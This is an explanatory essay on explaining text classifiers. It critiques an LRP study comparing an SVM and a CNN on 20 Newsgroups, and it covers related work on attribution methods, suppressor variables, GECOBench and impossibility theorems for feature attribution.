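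Arras and colleagues attribute the tie to the newsgroups' vocabularies, which differ enough for a weighted sum of word counts to separate most of the groups. They also cite an earlier study in which CNNs outperformed TFIDF-based linear classifiers only on datasets with millions of documents. Both classifiers were decent, but neither was at its limit. The best published accuracy on the dataset at the time was 83.0 percent, and the team stopped tuning the CNN once it performed reasonably well.

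### Heatmaps of one post

Arras and colleagues ran LRP on each classifier for two categories, sci.space and sci.med, producing four heatmaps of a sci.space test post that both classifiers labelled correctly. The post contains the words "sickness", "mental", "distress" and "weightlessness", so it could be mistaken for a medical one. In the SVM's heatmap for sci.med, "the", "is" and "of" are strongly coloured, some as positive evidence and some as negative, while "sickness", "mental" and "distress" count against medicine. The CNN's heatmaps colour far fewer words, mostly topical ones.

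The criticism of the SVM is thus mainly about its score for sci.med, the category it correctly rejected. The colours are scaled within each heatmap, so even small scores for "the" would look vivid if no word in the post counted strongly for or against sci.med.

Arras and colleagues call the negative score for "sickness" a mistake. The score looks odd to a reader, but it comes straight from the SVM's own formula, so it isn't an error by LRP. Here the negative weight for medicine pushed the post towards the right answer. It would also make sense within this dataset if people in the training posts wrote "sickness" mostly about astronauts, but the study gives no counts for the word, so we can't tell whether they did.

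"Weightlessness" is a clearer case of a difference that favours the CNN. The word does not occur in the training posts, so only the CNN, whose embeddings were learned separately, can highlight it.

### What the CNN's filters detect

Arras and colleagues attribute the sparseness of the CNN's heatmaps to max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's best match in the post. Max-pooling can't be the whole explanation. A post of 100 words has 99 pairs of neighbouring words, and each of the CNN's 800 filters keeps one pair, so every pair could get some colour. The heatmap stays sparse only if most of these best matches have small values or small weights.

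Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found something similar in CNNs they had trained to separate positive from negative reviews of films, electronic products and businesses. Each filter always selects a phrase from the text, even if none is a good match. They call the selected phrase a deliberate winner if it matches the filter well, and an accidental winner if it matches badly but still better than every other phrase in the text.

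To separate the two, they assigned each filter to the category for which it has the most weight. They then looked for the lowest threshold above which the network's prediction agreed with the filter's category at least 75 percent of the time, and set all values below it to zero. On the film reviews, this removed about 44 percent of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99 percent of its values without harm to the network.

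Their examples include a favourable review of an electronic product that "offers good protection". The review contained nothing negative, so a filter for negative reviews gave its highest value to "good protection". A heatmap that marked every winner equally would make that phrase look like a complaint. LRP has no threshold, but it distributes the score in proportion to the values, so a winner with a low value should get only a faint colour. This probably helps make the CNN's heatmaps look tidy.

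Jacovi and colleagues also found that a single filter often detects several unrelated patterns. One filter for positive business reviews responded to phrases such as "am so grateful" and to "go wrong", which reviewers nearly always use in saying that you can't go wrong with something. The network was using good evidence, even though anyone who saw "go wrong" highlighted in a positive review would suspect a mistake.

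Function words can also lower a filter's score for a phrase enough to rule it out. For one filter in the network for electronic products, the words in "is surprisingly good" contribute 2.3, 4.32 and 2.8, a total of 9.42. In "is not good", the middle word contributes −3.4 and the total falls to 1.7. Pooling is then likely to select another phrase. LRP's winner-take-all rule gives that phrase all the relevance and "not" none, even though "not" changed the result. A CNN's heatmap can therefore omit a function word on which the output depends. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would reveal its effect.

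A filter may give its highest scores to combinations of words that never appear in ordinary text. In one filter for positive product reviews, the highest-scoring words included "crt" for one position and "england" for another. Jacovi and colleagues think such scores are essentially random. Pooling keeps only each filter's highest-scoring phrase in a text. A word that seldom or never appears beside other high-scoring words is rarely in that phrase, so training does little to correct its score. Across the filters, the highest-scoring phrase in real reviews scored about 30 percent less than the best possible combination of words. The researchers suggest that someone could exploit this gap to fool the network by inserting strange phrases.

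These networks had 10 or 50 filters and two categories to separate, compared with 800 filters and twenty categories in the newsgroup study. The result about accidental winners should also apply to the newsgroup network, since it concerns the pooling step that both designs share. Negation probably matters less for topics, because a post that says a rocket did not reach orbit is still about space.

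### The top words for each newsgroup

Arras and colleagues also compiled lists of words for sci.space, sci.med and comp.graphics. For each list, they ran LRP on all test posts with that newsgroup as the target, whatever the post's true group, and sorted the words by score. The CNN's list for sci.space starts with "spacecraft" (11.0), "orbit" (10.8), "NASA" (8.6) and "Mars" (7.8), and its list for sci.med with "symptoms" (7.3), "treatments" (6.6) and "medication" (6.4). The preprint gives thirty words for each group, and none of the ninety is a function word or looks like the name of someone who posted there. Some, such as "SMOS" on the space list, never occurred in the training posts.

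The SVM's lists are less tidy. "She" is in 20th place for sci.med, and the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" are in 7th, 13th and 20th place for sci.space. Arras and colleagues went back to the posts to find out why:

| Word | SVM's list | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | sci.med, 20th | 18 occurrences in one sci.med test post |
| "pat" | sci.space, 7th | In training posts from 16 newsgroups, but 54.1% of its occurrences are in sci.space |
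| "henry" | sci.space, 13th | 201 occurrences in training posts, 79.1% of them in sci.space |
| "nicho" | sci.space, 20th | In nine training posts, all from sci.space |

The three names are spurious cues of the same kind as "keith". They probably belong to regular contributors, whose signatures and quoted messages were still in the posts. LRP correctly showed that the SVM had learned to associate "henry" with sci.space, which worked in this dataset but would be useless elsewhere.

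"She" is harder to judge. It occurs 18 times in one post, which explains why its score there was so large, but not why it counted for medicine. The SVM almost certainly gave "she" a positive weight for that class, so the word must have been associated with sci.med in the training posts. Perhaps people there often describe the illness of a wife, mother or patient, in which case the link might hold in other collections too. Or a few long posts about one woman might be responsible. Arras and colleagues report how the names are distributed over the newsgroups but not how "she" is, and that count would help to decide between the two explanations.

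The ranking method also affects the lists. A word's rank depends on its largest score in any single post, so one unusual post can put it on the list. This is how a word from nine training posts can reach the top twenty. Scikit-learn's lists rank words by their average effect and would give "nicho" much less prominence.

Arras and colleagues also compiled the lists with squared gradients and saw no difference in quality. LRP and squared gradients agreed less within individual posts. Across 1,165 test posts from the three groups, they picked the same top word 81.9 percent of the time for the CNN, but only 50.9 percent for the SVM. For the top four words, agreement fell to 4.0 percent for the CNN and 1.6 percent for the SVM.

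An SVM doesn't have to produce lists like these. In *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to another linear SVM, which they trained on 10,000 paragraphs from scientific papers about ten types of cancer. They used a different TFIDF formula, which reduces a word's value to zero if the word occurs in every document, and added up each word's scores over all paragraphs in a category instead of taking the largest. The resulting word clouds for lung cancer look largely topical. "Patients" still ranked fairly high because its TFIDF values were large, although it had a low weight and does little to distinguish one type of cancer from another.

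Horn and colleagues then trained an SVM on the same paragraphs to recognise which section of a paper they came from. For one paragraph about lung cancer cells, the highlights changed completely with the task. The top phrases for discussion sections included "our study". Although "our" is a function word, the phrase is good evidence that the writers are discussing their own results. Both SVMs learned their tasks well, classifying 95 and 89.8 percent of the paragraphs correctly. The result makes it hard to blame odd highlights on linear SVMs themselves, though the data and categories differ from those in the newsgroup study, and a direct comparison would need both formulas applied to the same posts.

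### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues had the impression that the CNN gives better explanations, and they proposed an explanatory power index to support it with a number. The index, which is computed in four steps, measures how well a classifier's word scores can be used to sort documents by topic.

First, they run LRP on every test post for the category that the classifier predicted, right or wrong. Second, they turn the scores into a list of numbers for each post, called a document summary vector. For the SVM, this is simply the list of word scores, with a zero for each vocabulary word that is missing from the post. For the CNN, they multiply each word's embedding by the word's score and add up the results:

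*dᵢ* = sum over all words *t* of *Rₜ* × *xᵢ,ₜ*

where *xᵢ,ₜ* is the *i*-th number in the embedding of word *t*, and *Rₜ* is the word's LRP score. A second version for the CNN uses the separate score of each embedding number, *Rᵢ,ₜ*, in place of the word's total.

Suppose, for example, that the embedding of "orbit" is (2, 1), and that LRP gives its two numbers scores of 3 and −1. A heatmap would show only the word's total score, 2. The word-level version adds 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2) to the summary vector. The other version adds (3 × 2, −1 × 1) = (6, −1), which keeps information about which parts of the embedding the classifier used. A reader can't get that information from the colour of the word.

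Third, they rescale all vectors to the same length and split them at random into two halves. For each post in one half, a *K*-nearest-neighbours classifier finds the *K* most similar vectors in the other half and assigns the post to the newsgroup most common among them. Fourth, they repeat this for ten random splits and average the accuracy. They do this for different values of *K*, and the highest average is the index.

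These are the results for the SVM and the CNN with two-word filters:

| How the words are weighted | CNN, score per embedding number | CNN, score per word | SVM, score per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.8076 | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Squared gradient | 0.7993 | 0.7767 | 0.7837 |
| TFIDF, no classifier | – | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| All words equal, no classifier | – | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

The claim that the CNN's explanations are better rests on a score of 0.8076, against 0.7978 for the SVM. Each split tests about 3,750 posts, so the gap is about 37 posts. It is significant only at the 0.10 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. Researchers usually require the 0.05 level, which LRP does meet when compared with TFIDF weights.

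More seriously, the 0.8076 comes from scoring each number in a word's embedding, and a heatmap doesn't show those scores. With one score per word, the CNN gets 0.7847, which is below the SVM. The CNNs with one-word and three-word filters do slightly worse still, at 0.7792 and 0.7793. Arras and colleagues don't say whether the SVM's lead is significant, so it may not mean much either. But if the index measures the quality of highlighted words, as the paper's argument requires, the results don't favour the CNN.

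The two columns of word-level scores are also hard to compare. The CNN's vectors have 300 numbers, and similar words push them in similar directions. The SVM's have 70,631, one for each vocabulary word, and "orbit" is no closer to "shuttle" than to "antibiotics". TFIDF weights, which come from neither model, give an index of 0.6816 with embeddings and 0.7592 with a bag of words. The CNN's scores raise the index by 0.10 and the SVM's by 0.04, but the CNN's vectors start lower and have more room to improve. Arras and colleagues consider the index an unbiased comparison because the same kind of external classifier sorts both sets of vectors, but the two sets represent words differently.

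A deeper reason to doubt that the index measures the quality of explanations is that LRP explains the predicted category, so the prediction itself affects the vector. A useless attribution method could give all the credit to "the" whenever the SVM predicts sci.space, to "of" whenever it predicts sci.med, and to a different function word for each of the other newsgroups. If every post contained all twenty of these words, posts with the same prediction would have identical vectors, and their nearest neighbours would be other posts with that prediction. Most of those posts really belong to the predicted newsgroup, so the external classifier would usually repeat the SVM's answer. The index would be about 0.80, as high as for either real model, even though the highlights would contain no information about the evidence the SVM used.

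The best index values, 0.8076 and 0.7978, are suspiciously close to the two classifiers' accuracies, 0.8019 and 0.8010. Much of the index may just reflect the classifier's own accuracy, passed on through the vectors. Arras and colleagues say they built the vectors without supervision, which is true in the sense that they didn't use the correct labels of the test posts. But the classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled posts, and their predictions reflect that training.

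The same objection applies to the study's plots, which show the vectors of all test posts as points on a plane. The CNN's points form clear clusters by topic if the vectors use a separate score for each number in a word's embedding, while the SVM's points form a vague cross. Arras and colleagues take this as support for their view that humans can interpret the CNN more easily. But one would expect clusters if the vectors encode the predicted category, and people reading a heatmap don't see those clusters.

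The remaining evidence is the paper's own reading of the heatmaps and word lists, which is that the CNN is "subjectively" better at identifying relevant words. Many readers would agree, but this is a judgement of plausibility. The abstract goes further and describes the CNN as more comprehensible for humans.

### Four kinds of model on the same reviews

The newsgroup study compares one linear model with one kind of neural network, and it uses LRP for most of its results. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, varied both the model and the method. They trained linear SVMs and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They also trained BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM with an attention layer on top. An LSTM processes a text word by word while updating a running summary. The models had to recognise positive Yelp reviews of businesses, positive sentences from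 film reviews, and fake hotel reviews. On the Yelp reviews, accuracy ranged from 88.8 percent for XGBoost to 95.5 percent for BERT, with 92.3 percent for the main SVM.

For each text, they listed the most important words according to LIME, SHAP and a measure built into the model. The built-in measure is the absolute value of a word's weight for the SVM and attention for the neural networks. They compared pairs of lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the lists share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. Two lists of ten with five words in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

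One of their Yelp reviews praises a burrito restaurant, and the paper prints the ten top words for each model. These are the similarities to the SVM's list that follow from the printed words:

| Model | Built-in lists | LIME lists |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Lai and colleagues report that the pattern in this review holds generally. The word lists of the SVM and XGBoost resemble each other more than either resembles those of the neural networks, whichever method produces the lists. LIME's lists are also more similar across models than the lists from the models' built-in measures. On the film sentences, the top one or two words from the built-in measures of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random selections would. Lists were not consistently more similar when two models agreed on the label. For example, on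 the fake hotel reviews, agreement did not make the lists of the SVM and the LSTM more similar. This is direct evidence against the assumption that models with the same output must have the same reasons for it.

The burrito review raises a similar puzzle about "the". The SVM's built-in list is "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "even", "always", "can", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite". LIME's list for the same SVM starts with "the" and also contains "be", "and" and "you". This difference doesn't necessarily mean that LIME is wrong, even though the SVM's own weights might seem more reliable.

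But the two lists measure different things. The built-in measure ranks words by weight alone, ignoring their values in the review, so a rare word with a large weight ranks above a common one with a modest weight. LIME estimates the effect of removing a word. Since "the" occurs four times in this review, removing every occurrence could matter even if its weight is small. The proper comparison would be with a list of each word's weight multiplied by its value, which the paper doesn't include.

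LIME also had unusually poor information about this model. The SVM gave a label but no probability, so Lai and colleagues had it return 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. LIME could then estimate a word's influence only from copies in which the label flipped. With 1,000 copies of each review, the scores of words that rarely decide the label may be mostly noise, and "the" could be on the list by chance. The paper doesn't report how often the labels flipped. We can't tell from this example whether the SVM relied on "the".

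Across all three tasks, Lai and colleagues found that determiners, such as "the" and "a", are under-represented among the important words compared with their share of the texts. This need not conflict with the newsgroup heatmap, because a word can be highlighted often but still less than its frequency would suggest. Part of the result may also come from the counting, since each list can include "the" only once, however often the text repeats it. If the comparison with ordinary text counted every occurrence, determiners would look scarce on the lists even if the models treated all words alike.

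In their results, the mix of parts of speech among the important words is generally closer to that of ordinary text with LIME and SHAP than with the built-in methods. In the burrito review, LIME lists "and" as important for all four models, while the built-in method lists it only for XGBoost. So the number of highlighted function words depends partly on the attribution method, even when the model stays the same.

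### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies don't support a general rule that linear models highlight function words and neural networks highlight topical ones. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of sentiment classifiers, SHAP attributes a linear SVM's positive predictions to words like "good" and "excellent" and its negative ones to words like "boring" and "bad", all reasonable evidence of sentiment. The study calculates SHAP values for transformers by masking parts of the sentence, but for the SVM by multiplying weights by TF-IDF values. Any difference between the highlights could therefore come from the calculation as well as from the models.

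The accuracy gap has also changed since 2017 in some comparisons. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 89.33 percent for BERT and 86.95 for an SVM. But RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, reached only 86.51, so accuracy gives little reason to choose between RoBERTa and the SVM, as with the newsgroup classifiers.

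In *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), a linear SVM sorted life sciences texts into four classes, one of them disinformation, with an F1 score of 0.97. It associated words such as "re" (probably from "you're") and "your" with disinformation, giving them weights of 0.91 and 0.86. *Four Shades* interprets these words as signs of a colloquial style. This is reasonable, since writers who want to persuade people often address them directly. If it is right, "your" is real evidence that a list of topical words would miss. But the weights might also come from the particular websites in the collection. *Four Shades* favours linear models over large language models because people can inspect them, which is nearly the opposite of Arras and colleagues' conclusion.

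*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses linear classifiers as a reference for checking language models' explanations. It multiplies each word's TFIDF value by its weight and takes the largest positive and negative products as the evidence for and against a label. These products are exactly what each word contributes to the linear classifier's score, but a language model may have used other evidence. If the linear classifier had learned a cue like "henry", a language model that rightly didn't mention the word would seem to have left out evidence.

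*DocXEval* (2026) contrasts most sharply with the newsgroup study. It examines LayoutLMv3, a transformer for documents such as forms and receipts, and counts how often each word's score is in the top 1 percent. Stop words dominate the results on all five datasets, although plausible words such as "TOTAL" and "SUBTOTAL" also rank high for receipts. Some stop words may carry information, for example by separating one entry from the next. But because stop words dominate every category alike, *DocXEval* suggests that they rank high largely because they are frequent. A word that occurs twenty times on a page has twenty chances to reach the top 1 percent, while "SUBTOTAL" may have only one. Dividing each word's count by its number of occurrences would show how much of the dominance is due to frequency.

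## Why words like "the" receive credit

In the SVM, a word's score is its weight multiplied by its TFIDF value, plus a share of the constant. Arras and colleagues published these formulas, but not the weights or word counts behind their heatmaps. An example with made-up numbers can therefore illustrate how "the" could end up strongly coloured, but can't confirm that it happened this way in their post.

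### Twenty occurrences of "the"

Arras and colleagues calculated a word's TFIDF value as

count in the post × (1 + log[(1 + *N*) / (1 + *d*)])

where *N* is the number of training posts and *d* is the number of them that contain the word. Because of the 1 at the front, the factor in brackets never falls below 1, even for a word that occurs in every post. They mention this as part of the reason why the SVM doesn't entirely ignore words like "the".

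Suppose that a post contains "the" 20 times and "orbit" once. With 11,314 training posts and natural logarithms, a word that occurs in about 95 percent of the posts has a factor of 1.05, and a word that occurs in about 125 posts has a factor of 5.5. Suppose also that "orbit" has three times the weight of "the":

| | "the" | "orbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 20 | 1 |
| Factor | 1.05 | 5.5 |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.30 |
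| Contribution to the score | 2.1 | 1.65 |
| Contribution per occurrence | 0.105 | 1.65 |
| Contribution if the factor is ln(*N*/*d*) | 0.10 | 1.35 |

"The" contributes more than "orbit" only because it appears so many times. The table leaves out the step that rescales each post to the same length, but that step divides every value in a post by the same number, so "the" still contributes more.

The heatmap then exaggerates the difference. A bag of words doesn't record positions, so the SVM has only one score for all the occurrences of "the", and the heatmap shows that total at each one. A reader sees twenty words each coloured more strongly than "orbit", although 2.1 is their combined contribution. If the software divided the total among the occurrences, each "the" would have a sixteenth of the score of "orbit" and look almost white. The CNN's heatmaps have a separate score for each position,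 so some of the contrast between the two models may come from the colouring. Similarly, "she" would probably score too low for the SVM's sci.med list if its score were divided among its 18 occurrences in one post.

The last row of the table uses another common version of the factor, without the added 1. The contribution of "the" then almost disappears, while that of "orbit" falls by less than a fifth. These figures assume that the weights stay the same, but an SVM trained on the new values would have different ones. To contribute 2.1 again, "the" would need a weight of 2.1 instead of 0.10. Training penalises the sum of the squared weights, because a wide gap between the classes requires small weights. A weight 21 times as large would add 441 times as much to the penalty. "The" is therefore unlikely to regain its full contribution, but only retraining would show how much it regains.

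The rescaling step also lets "the" influence the output without getting credit for it. In an extreme case, the only words in a post from the SVM's vocabulary are "the" and "orbit". Their values are 21 and 5.5 before rescaling, and about 0.97 and 0.25 afterwards. If the post contained only "orbit", its rescaled value would be 1. The twenty occurrences of "the" thus cut the contribution of "orbit" from 0.30 to about 0.08, and would do so even if "the" had a weight of zero. LRP starts from the rescaled values, so it would give "the" no credit for this effect.

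### The constant in the SVM's scores

For the SVM, Arras and colleagues' LRP formula is

*Rᵢ* = *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*/*D*

where *b* is the constant for the newsgroup and *D* is the number of different words in the post that the SVM knows. Every one of these words gets the same share of the constant, whatever its weight.

The constant *b* is probably negative for most newsgroups. Each group has only about one in twenty posts, so the SVM's score should be negative when a post has no evidence either way. If *b* is −1 and a post has 150 different words, each word's share of *b* is −1/150, or about −0.0067. A medical word that contributes +0.004 to the score for sci.med ends up with 0.004 − 0.0067, or about −0.003. The heatmap would colour it blue, as evidence against medicine, even though it raised the SVM's score for sci.med.

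This might have happened to "sickness", "mental" and "distress", which the SVM's heatmap marks as evidence against sci.med. Their negative scores don't prove that their weights were negative. Arras and colleagues didn't test this or report the three weights, which would show whether it happened. If the heatmap colored the words a strong blue, the constant is a less likely cause, because it shifts each word's score only slightly.

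The constant shifts every word's score equally, so it can't be the reason "the" stands out from other words. It matters most for words with scores near zero, where it can change the colour. Showing the constant as a separate number beside the heatmap would prevent this.

### Why the CNN's heatmaps hide function words

Max-pooling removes the advantage of frequent words because it keeps only each filter's highest score. Twenty occurrences of "the" add up in the SVM's count, but in a filter they only provide more word pairs that could produce that score.

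The CNN's embeddings also leave out some function words. The embeddings came from a table of 3 million words and phrases that Google had published. In *Google's trained Word2Vec model in Python*, McCormick reports that the table contains "the", "also" and "should" but not "a", "and" or "of". Arras and colleagues represented every missing word by a list of zeros. They then standardised the input by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a missing word probably reached the network as one number repeated 300 times. Either way, the CNN could not distinguish "of" from "and", or from a misspelling that the table also lacks.

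If the repeated number is close to zero, LRP can give "of" little more than a share of the filters' constants. The lack of colour on "of" in the CNN's heatmap is then no sign that the network learned to ignore a word without topical meaning, because Google's table has no entry for "of" and the network's input did not identify the word. The SVM had a separate weight for "of" in each newsgroup. A fairer comparison would also remove the words missing from Google's table from the SVM's vocabulary, or use embeddings that include them.

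A word missing from Google's embedding table still takes up a position, so it can affect the CNN's output. In "crew of NASA", where "of" is missing, a two-word filter covers "crew" and a blank, then a blank and "NASA", but never "crew" and "NASA" together. "The" is in the table, so a missing embedding can't explain its pale highlight. The highlight could be pale because of pooling, because of small weights, or because the network learned to use other words.

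### Correlated words

A high count produces a large score only if the word's weight isn't zero. Training may give "the" a nonzero weight because writers in one newsgroup use it more often, because its frequency rises and falls with that of other words, or because of a chance pattern in the training posts.

Suppose that "keith" and "caltech" always occur together with equal values, as they might in a signature. If the pair needs a total weight of 1, the classifier can give each word 0.5, or give one word 1 and the other 0, and its output will be the same for every post. The squared penalty used by a standard SVM favours the even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5 and 1² + 0² is 1. The lasso penalises absolute values, which add up to 1 in both cases, so one word may get all the credit even though both carry the same evidence. With the SVM's penalty, a function word can share the weight of a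 more useful word whose frequency follows a similar pattern.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this by proving that if equally good models can rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no complete ranking can both match each model and stay the same after retraining. They report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores of about 25 models and accepting ties between features that can't be separated. This is a preprint by independent researchers, and others still need to check the percentage, but the central argument is short and follows from its premise.

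The result applies less directly to the newsgroup SVM. With a squared penalty, only one set of weights is best for given data, so retraining with a different random seed shouldn't change the ranking, though training on a different sample of posts could. A CNN starts from random weights, so its ranking could change even with the same posts.

### Suppressor variables

In the "keith" and "caltech" example, both words are associated with the category. A classifier can also give a large weight to a feature that has no association with the category, because it uses that feature to cancel noise in another one. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues used a two-feature example to show how misleading these weights can be.

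Let the class *z* be +1 or −1. The feature *x*₁ measures the class plus some noise *η*, and *x*₂ measures only the noise:

*x*₁ = *z* + *η*, *x*₂ = *η*

With the weights 1 and −1, the score is

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = *z* + *η* − *η* = *z*

so the classifier is always right. The four cases below use noise of +2 or −2:

| Class *z* | Noise *η* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
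| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The sign of *x*₁ alone gives the right class in only two of the four cases. *x*₂ is +2 once and −2 once in each class, so it can't predict the class on its own. Yet its weight is as large as *x*₁'s, and the classifier can't get all four cases right without it.

"The" could play this part in a text classifier. Imagine that people in every newsgroup write "space" once for every ten uses of "the", in phrases like "disk space", and that posts in sci.space contain two more. A long post from another group with 30 uses of "the" has three uses of "space". So does a short sci.space post with 10 uses of "the". The count of "space" can't separate the two posts, but the score

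"space" − 0.1 × "the"

is 0 for the first and 2 for the second. "The" gets a negative weight for sci.space even if it is equally common in all the newsgroups, because it shows how many uses of "space" to expect in a post of that length. Arras and colleagues' rescaling already corrects for length to some extent, and nobody has shown that "the" was a suppressor in their SVM. But the example is a case that the labels "spurious cue" and "overlooked evidence" don't fit well. The model relies on the word for good reason, and the word still isn't a sign of any topic.

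Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with a pattern, the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the table, the covariance is (3 − 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1 for *x*₁ and (2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = 0 for *x*₂, so the suppressor receives no credit. For a linear classifier, the pattern is the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. Brain researchers use this correction on linear SVMs, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

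The correction can highlight features that the classifier doesn't use. If a third feature also followed the class but had a weight of zero, its covariance with the output would still be positive, so the pattern would highlight it. A pattern is therefore good for learning which words go with a topic, but a poor guide to which words affect the classifier's output.

### Which methods credit a suppressor

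Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what the main attribution methods do in a more general version of this example. Both features have random noise, with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation of *c*. Only *x*₁ depends on the class. The weights of the best possible classifier are in the ratio

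*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* × *s*₁ / *s*₂

so the suppressor has a weight whenever the noise is correlated. If *c* is 0.8 and *s*₁ is three times *s*₂, that weight is 2.4 times as large as the weight of the informative feature. Ignoring all but the top-scoring features wouldn't help in that case.

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. A simple deletion test does too, because removing *x*₂ makes the classifier worse. Haufe's pattern and a few other methods that use the relationships between features in the data give it zero. Shapley values credit the suppressor if they divide up the model's output, but not if they divide up a particular measure of how well the model fits the labels.

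Wilming and colleagues treat these scores as failures because they define importance in terms of the data, so that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the category. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study from the same group, defends this definition by arguing that people usually assume such an association when they see a feature highlighted. That fairly describes how someone would read a heatmap with "the" in red.

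A defender of attribution can reply that the score is faithful to the model. If *x*₂ rises by 1, the output falls by 1, and a score of zero would hide this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a high score for a protected attribute, such as gender, doesn't necessarily mean that the model "uses" the attribute, since the model may only be removing related variation from other features. This seems to stretch the meaning of "uses". An applicant whose score changes when "she" becomes "he" has reason to object, whatever statistical purpose the word serves. The critics are right that the highlight doesn't show that the word is associated with the category, but the model does depend on the word.

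The definition also works badly for words that matter only in combination. Suppose a collection of reviews contains "not good" and "not bad" equally often. "Not" occurs as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so it has no association with the label on its own. By this definition, any highlight on it is a mistake, but a classifier that ignored "not" would get those reviews wrong. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only linear data and one feature at a time, and that interacting features need a better definition.

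### Pronouns as the right answer

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied the same definition to text. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and rewrote each in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The classifier has to identify which version it is given. Only the altered words, many of them pronouns, are evidence for the answer, so the test counts a highlight on "she" as correct and one on "heart" as wrong.

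In a second dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" stays "Aunt" in all three versions. They trained BERT in four ways, from adjusting only its last layer to adjusting nearly the whole network. All four of the resulting models correctly classified at least 98.7 percent of the test sentences in the first dataset, where every gendered word changes, and at least 90.2 percent in the second.

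A heatmap's grade was the sum of the scores on altered words, after the scores in each sentence were rescaled to total 1. If the first two words of a four-word sentence were altered and the scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, the grade is 0.9. Missing the second altered word does not lower the grade, because a model might need only one of the two.

For BERT, most methods got grades below 0.25 on the dataset with fewer changes, and often above 0.25 on the other. Integrated gradients did best throughout. These grades are hard to judge without knowing what chance would produce. In "She touches the heart of her Aunt", two of the seven words refer to the subject's gender, so assigning random scores to the words would get a grade of 2/7, or 0.29, on average. If "Aunt" counts too, the average would be 3/7, or 0.43.

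The grades also varied with how the model was trained. When every gendered word had changed, versions of BERT with retrained or adjusted embeddings got higher grades than a version with only a new last layer, although all of them were almost equally accurate. A small attention model trained only on these sentences got much higher grades than BERT with nearly every method. Wilming and colleagues think BERT's low grades are partly due to its earlier training on other texts, which contain gender stereotypes.

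If they are right, some of the "wrong" highlights may be faithful. In one sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" for one version of BERT and to "Bella" for another. The second version may have learned elsewhere that Bella is a woman's name. The name could raise the score for "female" in all three versions of the sentence without changing the final answer. Highlighting "Bella" lowers the attribution method's grade, although the method may have found a real association in the model. Wilming and colleagues concede that developers can't tell from such a highlight whether the model is biased or something else produced the score.

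No method in the comparison did better than a baseline that scores each word by the covariance between its TFIDF value and the label. This baseline doesn't use the classifier, so it would give the same scores for a perfect model and a broken one. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that pointing to the evidence in the data is only one goal of explanation. GECOBench is a good test of whether highlights do this, but a low score doesn't show that they misrepresent the model.

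### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone who sees only a feature's score can work out how the model would respond to a change in that feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

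One feature is enough to show the idea. Let the input be *x* = 1 and the baseline 0, and take two models that both output 0 at the baseline:

- Model A rises to 1 at *x* = 0.9 and then stays flat.
- Model B rises to 1.5 at *x* = 0.9 and then falls steeply, passing through 1 at *x* = 1 and reaching 0.5 at *x* = 1.1.

Models A and B both output 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. Raising the feature slightly does nothing in A but lowers the output in B. The score doesn't show this difference because it depends on the outputs at the two ends of the path, while the effect of a small change depends on the slope at the input.

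The theorem extends this to inputs with many features. For any two ways the output might respond near the input, there are two models, one that behaves each way, for which the feature gets the same score. In the worst case, any rule for choosing between them from the scores alone is no better than a coin flip. The proof requires features that can vary continuously, a baseline at least partly outside the region in question, and a class of models flexible enough to behave as A and B do. Neural networks are usually flexible enough. Linear models aren't, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the usual methods describe them correctly.

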